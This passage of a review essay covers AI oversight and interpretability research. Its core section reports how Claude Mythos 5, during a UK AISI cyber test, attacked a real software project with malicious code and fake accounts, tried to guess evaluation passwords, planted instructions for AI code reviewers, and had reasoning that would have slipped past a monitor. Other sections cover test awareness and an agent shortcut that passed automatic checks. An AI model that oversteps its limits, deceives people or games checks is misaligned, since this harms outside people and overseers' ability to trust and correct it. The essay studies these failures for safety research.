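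Monitors built on translation tools already run in production, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools make false claims, and they can miss relevant content when only some tokens are translated. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the translations showed less suspicion of being tested than Claude's own text did, because the suspicion took up only a small part of a long response and the 50 randomly chosen tokens mostly missed it.

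Related tools let an investigator ask for something more specific. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open questions about activations. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. However, a direct question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%.

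### Explanation as a conversation

The wording of questions matters even more if the explanation is a whole conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should teach users about its own behaviour. The model would work out what the user already knows, offer explanations without being asked and adapt them during the conversation. The paper contains no experiments.

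The ticket agent could first ask whether the office worker knows it keeps notes. It could then explain that an old note about cheap fares influenced the purchase, and ask what the worker expects the agent to buy without the note. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging such teaching by whether people can predict what the model will do in new cases. If the worker predicts the direct train but the agent buys the 07:31 again, the explanation has failed, even if the worker found it convincing.

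Each reply depends on the earlier ones, so two auditors could come away with different explanations of one purchase. One who asks whether the note was to blame might be told that it was, while another who asks whether the agent picked the first train on the list might be told that instead. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare, since the user's replies are part of the method. Holding the model's randomness fixed would not help much, because small differences in what users write can still lead to very different replies.

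One proposal is for the model to write a summary at the end, which others could read and criticise, and for language models to play the user in early tests. A summary gives an auditor a document to examine, but another conversation could have produced a different summary. It would be more useful if it contained predictions others could test, such as what the agent buys when the note is missing.

The proposal also assumes that the model can explain its behaviour accurately. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that models often cannot do this, and hope that user and model can work out the reasons together. For high-stakes work with models that may deceive, they consider direct inspection more suitable. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with researchers questioning a model while altering its activations and checking for contradictions.

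### From single answers to long runs

Most of this evidence comes from single answers. Zhou and colleagues used one question with up to three pieces of added information, and Li and colleagues had their explainers predict a letter or a word. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines ten open models on short tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with longer runs, including coding tasks. They also gave their translator to an AI agent tasked with finding the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model, and the agent could succeed without seeing that model's training data. But each translation covers one activation at one point in the run. The tests did not measure whether a series of translations can identify which earlier message an action depended on.

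Training an explainer for that question would take a lot of compute. For the ticket agent's purchase, 20 unchanged replays and 20 without each of the five earlier components come to 120 runs. Li and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of examples, and even 10,000 purchases would require 1.2 million runs. Leave-one-out scores would take far less compute, at six passes through the model per purchase. But they assign almost no credit to the old note about cheap fares, so an explainer trained on them would learn to leave it out.

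## Replaying an incident to find out why a model attacked a real project

Training an explainer on replays could take more than a million of them, but explaining one serious action can take just a few hundred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes and concluded that the network obtained software from a public website. It then picked a project on that site, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real developer with no connection to the test, to accept the code.

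The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI admitting that these choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some exercises also had mistaken instructions, which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 such runs, it says, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway.

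AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the model's 43 runs were affected. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had realised its actions were real, or how far it had believed the situation was fictional. AISI and Anthropic each published an inquiry into this on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) briefly introduces AISI's findings, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

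### What the log contained

The investigators had a transcript of the agent's actions, the results of its tool calls and a version of its reasoning. The run was so long that the program had to replace the history with a summary, as Codex does. The summary listed what the agent had tried and found, and what it planned to do next. It also referred to real people as "personas" and described parts of the real internet as simulated, so the agent kept working from notes in which the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

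The reasoning in the original log included a refusal to continue, but Järviniemi and colleagues think that a separate model wrote it, so it may not show that Mythos 5 objected to its own attack. Some systems store a summary of an agent's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and the model that writes the summary can refuse to describe an attack. When the team logged new runs this way, such refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of them, depending on the model.

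The main hypothesis was that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. The team wanted to learn how consistently the model claimed this, how the claim related to the attack, and whether the information available to the model justified the claim.

### Changing the notes and continuing the run

The replays started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. The team summarised everything up to then, replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, such as "people" for "personas", and let the model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns without internet access. Another model, Claude Opus 5, used information from the original transcript to invent a plausible result for each tool call. Opus 5 also judged whether Mythos 5 had kept attacking, and counted preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

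The team then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some were evidence that the maintainer was real, for example that the account was much older than the exercise. In others, the team stated directly that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that an attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the flag. The team tested nine versions of the summary, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, and replayed each version 25 times on each of ten models, for a total of 225 replays per model.

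In a separate test, the model received the same summary but had to answer a question instead of continuing the task. One question was whether an attack would harm a real person.

The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. With about four of them in the summary, it began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its attack rate stayed the same, and with all 16 it went on attacking in 25 of 25 replays. (The 95% interval for that result runs from 86% to 100%.)

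Finally, the team added a section to Mythos 5's notes headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo what the model had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find concerning. But the drop from 25 to 3 was by far the largest effect of any change they made to the notes.

### What a change without effect rules out

The clarifications about the maintainer did not reduce Mythos 5's attacks, so missing information is a poor explanation of why it continued. The model was not simply ignoring the summary, because the ban did reduce the attacks.

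A false belief is harder to rule out. The team could change the text the model read but could not control how the model interpreted it. Mythos 5 sometimes still called the maintainer simulated after reading that the maintainer was real, so it may have attacked because of a belief that the clarifications had failed to correct.

The replays also left the agent's plan in place. Even with all 16 clarifications, the summary still listed the malicious code change among its ranked next steps. If the agent mostly follows the plan in its notes, it would carry on however many facts about the maintainer were added, and would usually stop when the notes included an instruction to stop. This explanation fits the results about as well as any in the report. A replay that deleted only the plan would help to test it.

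Järviniemi and colleagues prefer a different explanation, motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task instead of weighing the evidence. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was bait or that an AI agent ran it, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

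That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so there were plenty of good arguments for saying so and little need for bad ones. A model trained much of the time in simulated environments might also assume that everything is staged, whether or not this helps with the task.

Another experiment addresses part of this objection. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the team asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it find the flag. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from these runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1. A fixed assumption that everything is staged would not explain why Mythos 5 gave these answers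 more often as the attack went on. But with every turn, the context contained more of the model's own text treating the maintainer as a target, and the model may have been staying consistent with that text.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacked information about the maintainer | Clarifications reduce attacks | The attack rate did not change |
| The model ignored the summary | A ban has no effect | Attacks fell from 25 of 25 to 3 of 25 |
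| The model followed the plan in its notes | Facts have little effect, a ban has a large one | As predicted, but no replay removed the plan |
| The model believed what suited the task | It calls the maintainer simulated more often as the attack goes on | As predicted, but its own earlier text could have the same effect |

Another result fits motivated reasoning less well. When the team told the models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back, Mythos 5 answered "simulated" every time, while the other models answered "real" in most runs. A wish to complete the attack should have mattered less here, since the models' task was now to find out. However, the investigation did take place in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a model should reasonably have concluded.

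### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

Other models' actions also conflicted with their answers, as Mythos 5's did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack from a given summary, even though they said, when asked about that summary, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, when the team asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the conflict was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

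The answers and the attacks come from different runs, and the question directs the model's attention to harm, which nothing in the runs with attacks does. The answers therefore don't show that the models knew they were doing harm when they attacked. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks. In many of the others, the model may never have considered the harm, which would be a different fault from considering it and going ahead.

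Some runs do show a model considering whether the setting is real. In one, Mythos 5 was planning to post hidden instructions in a public discussion. It noted that another person in the discussion was real, but called the setting "presumably staged" and went on planning. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, as the tests of self-explanation showed, and Järviniemi and colleagues accept that they have no clear way to verify it. They add that they could not have understood the incident without this reasoning.

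The team thinks Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain the conflict, but AISI does not have the training details needed to test this.

### One event and many replays

The replays show how Mythos 5 tends to behave from one point in the run, but not what happened inside the model on the day of the attack. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in only 9 of its 43 original runs (21%), so the 25 out of 25 result doesn't mean the attack was close to inevitable from the start. By the time the replays begin, Mythos 5 has already found the project, opened an account and posted a message with hidden instructions. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. Replays from a late point are therefore little help in explaining why Mythos 5 chose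 this route, which is probably what AISI would most like to know.

Even the replays without clarifications differ from the original run, because they use neutral wording and invented tool results. The team made these changes to avoid misleading the models, but as a result nobody can tell from the replays how much the words "persona" and "sim" contributed to the attack. Mythos 5 kept attacking under the neutral wording, so it did not need those words to continue, but there is no attack rate for the original wording to compare with. The words may also have mattered earlier, when the agent was still deciding whether to involve the maintainer.

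Replays also cannot show the effect of a condition that is the same in every run. All the models ran without the filters against cyberattacks and with apparent access to the internet. Turning the filters on might have reduced the attack rate to zero, but the experiment would still have attributed none of the attack to their absence. AISI's findings about the model therefore do not reduce AISI's responsibility for the design of the test.

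### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the behaviour was specific to one run, AISI also built 100 simulated exercises. Each starts with notes about a long series of failed attempts, and the question is whether the agent then turns on somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason its reasoning gave when it did not:

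| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
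| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's rate may be an underestimate, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of space for its history.

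Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of these runs, but it often continued the attack in replays of the incident. The two results aren't directly comparable, because preparing an attack was enough to count in the replays. Still, the contrast suggests that a model that rarely starts an attack may continue one it finds half finished in its notes.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected more often that AISI was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would respect the limits of the task. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment 45% of the time, much less often than the newer models did. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only for the test, in which case its score would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

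Suspecting that the internet is simulated can have the opposite effect, making a model's score look worse than its behaviour in the real world, if the model attacks because it correctly concludes that nobody real can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident for the same reason. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously whatever the model says about being in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly said that it was in one.

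Models' awareness of being tested has continued to rise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's own audits, which look for signs in a model's internal activity that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects what it does. Such signs appeared in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema objects, these figures do not show whether the awareness makes the models behave better or worse, or by how much. To measure that, an experiment would have to compare the same model with and without the suspicion, for example by altering its internal activity.

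### Where the two inquiries differ

According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, but AISI says it can't separate the effect of training from that of greater awareness of being tested. The evidence supports AISI's caution, since alignment training and test awareness both changed from one model to the next.

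Anthropic also read the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 broke the rules. In six, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer that ran the evaluation, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI programs that review code. The conduct was therefore not limited to one maintainer, which AISI could not have learned by replaying a single transcript.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", while AISI writes of invalid justifications and training that failed to carry over. The fake accounts were plainly deceptive. But Mythos 5 meant to deceive a real person only if it believed the maintainer was one, and the replays don't settle whether it did.

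Their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because the two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Each also had a stake in the outcome, since the incident involved Anthropic's model and AISI's test. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside review.

### Logs that nobody had read

The attack took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had been recording everything the agent did, but it learned of the problem from unusual data transfers rather than from someone reading the transcripts. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed the data leaving its systems on 28 July. Staff then went through the 122 runs and published their first findings on 4 August. They later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers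 in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August, while collecting files for METR.

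It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

Anthropic has notified everyone affected, but in the January case the warning came at least six months after the break-in.

| Case | When it happened | When the organisation found it | When it went public |
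| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the software project | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Break-in by Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |

Investigators can replay an incident months later if the transcript survives, but the people affected need a warning sooner. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in progress.

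Faster review will not catch everything if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 also mistook real targets for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor, a program that checks transcripts after a run, would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. AISI's security team was alerted to the later incident by data transfers, which did not include the model's reasoning.

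## What people can and cannot check from an agent's trace

Most people who use an agent decide whether to accept its work without replaying the run. They rely on what they see on the screen, usually a list of steps with a reason for each. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can find an agent's mistakes this way. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

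### What people missed in the list of steps

Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and checked the results. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
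| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the pizza task, one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

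In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

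A person and an agent made these errors together, and the study tested only one display, so it cannot show how many a better trace would have prevented. It does show that people can read a trace and still believe something false. Most participants found the text too long or repetitive, and several checked only the final result.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

The second study tested three shorter displays on people returning to a finished task. The researchers made the displays by hand and kept the full trace available beside them:

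- The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display was a short text that justified the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- The specification was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants had to say whether the agent's answer was correct. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a good judgement. The last column gives the average rank when participants ordered the three displays and the original Magentic-UI by preference, where 1 is best:

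| Display | Good judgements of wrong answers | Good judgements of right answers | Average time | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s | 2.08 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it makes the plan easy to follow without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly. For example, the agent may have visited the right website but misread the price.

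However, each display had its own three tasks, so the wrong answers in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to spot. People also took the longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two displays.

Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. A list of steps can easily leave assumptions out, because an agent can make them without taking a separate step. For example, an agent comparing museum memberships might assume the user will bring no guests. One participant also valued the specification for showing what the agent could not find.

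### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

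The researchers report the results as effect sizes, which make it possible to compare measurements in different units. An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds:

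(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.67

A correction for small samples brings this to −0.65. The minus sign means the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
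| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7) when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught no more errors with the new interface, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers in each case. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which nobody rejected with the new interface. People who missed an error were also more confident in their judgement with the new interface.

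The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. An automatic version that read the same trace could make the same mistake. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when Mythos 5's reasoning made an attack look legitimate. A checklist filled in from the websites might work better because it would give people independent evidence.

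Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Every participant still thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one pointed out that they could check single facts but not whether the search was complete. A trace lists only the sources the agent opened, so it doesn't show whether the agent missed better ones.

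Twelve people are too few to measure effects of this size. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study cannot rule out either. By a rough calculation, a study in which twelve people each try two interfaces has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if it is about 0.9 or larger. For an effect of 0.2, the study would need around 200 people.

The results for caught and missed errors are even less certain, because they compare judgements that may come from different people and different questions. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Small studies are better at showing that a problem can occur than at estimating how often it does. One person who believes a false statement about a cart is enough to show that it can occur.

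### Explanations that persuade

People often cannot check an answer at all, and this may include some who receive an explanation because the law entitles them to one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

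The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw the model's full written reasoning, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, which a different model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust | Rated helpful |
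| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | – |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw the full reasoning accepted 75 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so their false trust was 54 / (75 + 54) = 41.9%.

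Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their tables support this for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points, left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, and led to the same overall accuracy as two-sided arguments. Summaries also slightly improved both acceptance rates. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation, although the introduction reports that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

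People make different mistakes when they see the full reasoning than when they see arguments on both sides. Given the same 200 answers, they would wrongly accept 54 and wrongly reject 25 with the full reasoning, and wrongly accept 47 and wrongly reject 32 with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments are better for approving payments, where accepting a mistake is expensive. For restaurant suggestions, needless rejections might be the greater nuisance.

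Even this difference may be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and the paper reports no significance tests for it. Two-sided arguments worked best for people who thought they could solve the problem with more time. Among people who said they could not solve it, the full reasoning led to slightly higher accuracy than two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%) and slightly lower false trust.

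The last column shows people's ratings of whether the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided argument was rated highest, although another model wrote it under instructions to defend the answer, right or wrong. The acting model's own reasoning was rated lowest. When people found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. A system that learned from its listeners' approval, as COMPASS does for plans, would favour the one-sided argument.

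All these explanations were for single answers that the model gave without tools. An agent's trace is longer and includes results from outside the model, so people have more to read but can also check more.

### Showing what the agent left behind

A display can help people more with finding out what an agent did than with checking whether its answer is right. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can work on a user's own computer and install add-ons called skills. Twelve knew that a skill might be risky but had no clear idea of what one could do. Many also doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything it had added. They wanted warnings beforehand and a way to find out afterwards what the agent had changed.

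Peng and Li designed a display called AgentTrace with five views: a timeline, the files and services the agent touched, the permission it had for each action, what prompted the action, and the changes that remained after the task. The last of these might include a new program, an edited settings file or a scheduled task. Twelve other people used AgentTrace and an ordinary summary with a simplified log to review three scripted tasks:

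| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

When given the summary, people often made vague plans, such as uninstalling the agent, but with AgentTrace they more often named the settings file or scheduled task to inspect.

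The test favoured AgentTrace in some ways. Many questions were about facts that it lists in a separate view, and people saw the same scenarios with both displays, so they could remember details from the first. AgentTrace was also a mock-up, and the researchers supplied it with complete information. A working version would have to record changes on the computer itself, because an agent's account might leave some out.

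Developers instead need a display that shows which part of the system to repair. For *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners and then built a tool that turns the log of a team of agents into a flowchart. A language model scores the result of each task, and users can add comments and edit the agents' instructions. Eight people tried to improve two badly configured teams, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They worked both with XAgen and with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial log viewer.

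Participants in the XAgen study rated the tool higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and they liked its flowchart most. In the Magentic-UI study, a flowchart was the least popular of the new displays. The different tasks may explain this, since a flowchart of the agents helps a developer see where to look but does not help a user judge an answer.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections were right. This matters because some participants copied the scoring model's reasons into the agents' new instructions. Language models often misidentified the step that caused a failure in the Who&When tests, so a developer who likes the tool could still repair the wrong agent.

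### Taking part while the agent works

Another remedy is to involve people before the agent finishes its work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Pista that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula, the cells involved and a reason. The user can then ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative while keeping the original. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks it once instead of looking through 500 highlighted cells.

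Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without it. An average of 2.12 problems were detected per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, including problems that the software pointed out. Corrections took less effort with Pista, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because users didn't have to describe the whole task again.

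People also felt more in control with Pista and explained the agent's work in more detail. Their explanations mentioned things such as steps, formulas or reasons 4.38 times on average, up from 2.94. But Pista had just shown them the formulas and reasons, so some people may have been repeating what they had read.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires taking part in the work rather than better ways of reviewing it afterwards. Their results support this for people's sense of control, but give little support for it on spreadsheet quality. The comparison version offered only a summary, so the study cannot show that taking part is better than reviewing with a good display. Taking part can also lead to overreliance, as with one participant who trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

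### Speed, confidence, satisfaction and accuracy

Whether these explanations succeeded depends on the measure:

| Explanation | Speed or effort | Confidence or trust | Satisfaction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magentic-UI with checklist | Perhaps faster | Higher, especially when people missed an error | Liked, but hard to learn | No more errors caught |
| One-sided argument | Not reported | More right and wrong answers accepted | Most often rated helpful | 58%, against 54% with the answer only |
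| AgentTrace | Not reported | Higher | Rated higher for understanding and control | Higher on factual questions |
| XAgen | Not measured | Not reported | Higher | Not measured |
| Pista | Shorter corrections | Higher | Higher | About the same |

People can use their confidence to decide when to check again only if it is lower when they are wrong. In the third Magentic-UI study, confidence with the ordinary trace averaged about 4.5 when people's judgement was right and 3.3 when it was wrong. With the new interface, it averaged 4.5 when they were right and 4.8 when they were wrong. These figures rest on only 13 and 11 wrong judgements, but they suggest that the new interface removed a useful warning sign. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would probably have considered the new interface an improvement.

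### A right number from the wrong method

Some work requires more than a correct result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on the kind of work it does. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

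The result passed the automatic check because that fly happened to be close to the average. To use invented numbers, if three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second, the average is 5, which is also the middle fly's result. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the record of the agent's work. They could then reject a method that could easily fail on the next group of flies, but they had to know the right method to see what was wrong.

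In another task, the agent had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the shift is too small to see in a graph. The lead researcher checked the graphs for the alternating movement of the left and right legs, which can reveal that the agent plotted the wrong thing but not that the labels are off by one frame. Comparing the labels with a few hand-labelled frames would be more likely to catch this error.

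Careful review also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a run in which the agent team Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log had 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the third Magentic-UI study, people had similar links between a checklist and the trace but still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers.

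Their advice to organisations may therefore matter more. They recommend giving reviewers enough time and training, and deciding in advance who may stop an agent, demand a new run or reject a result. The fieldwork covers only one laboratory, so it cannot show how common such shortcuts are. But a scientist who finds one in a result that passed every automatic check will need the authority to reject that result. Without that authority, Passi and Singh warn, users may take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

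## What European law requires to be logged and explained

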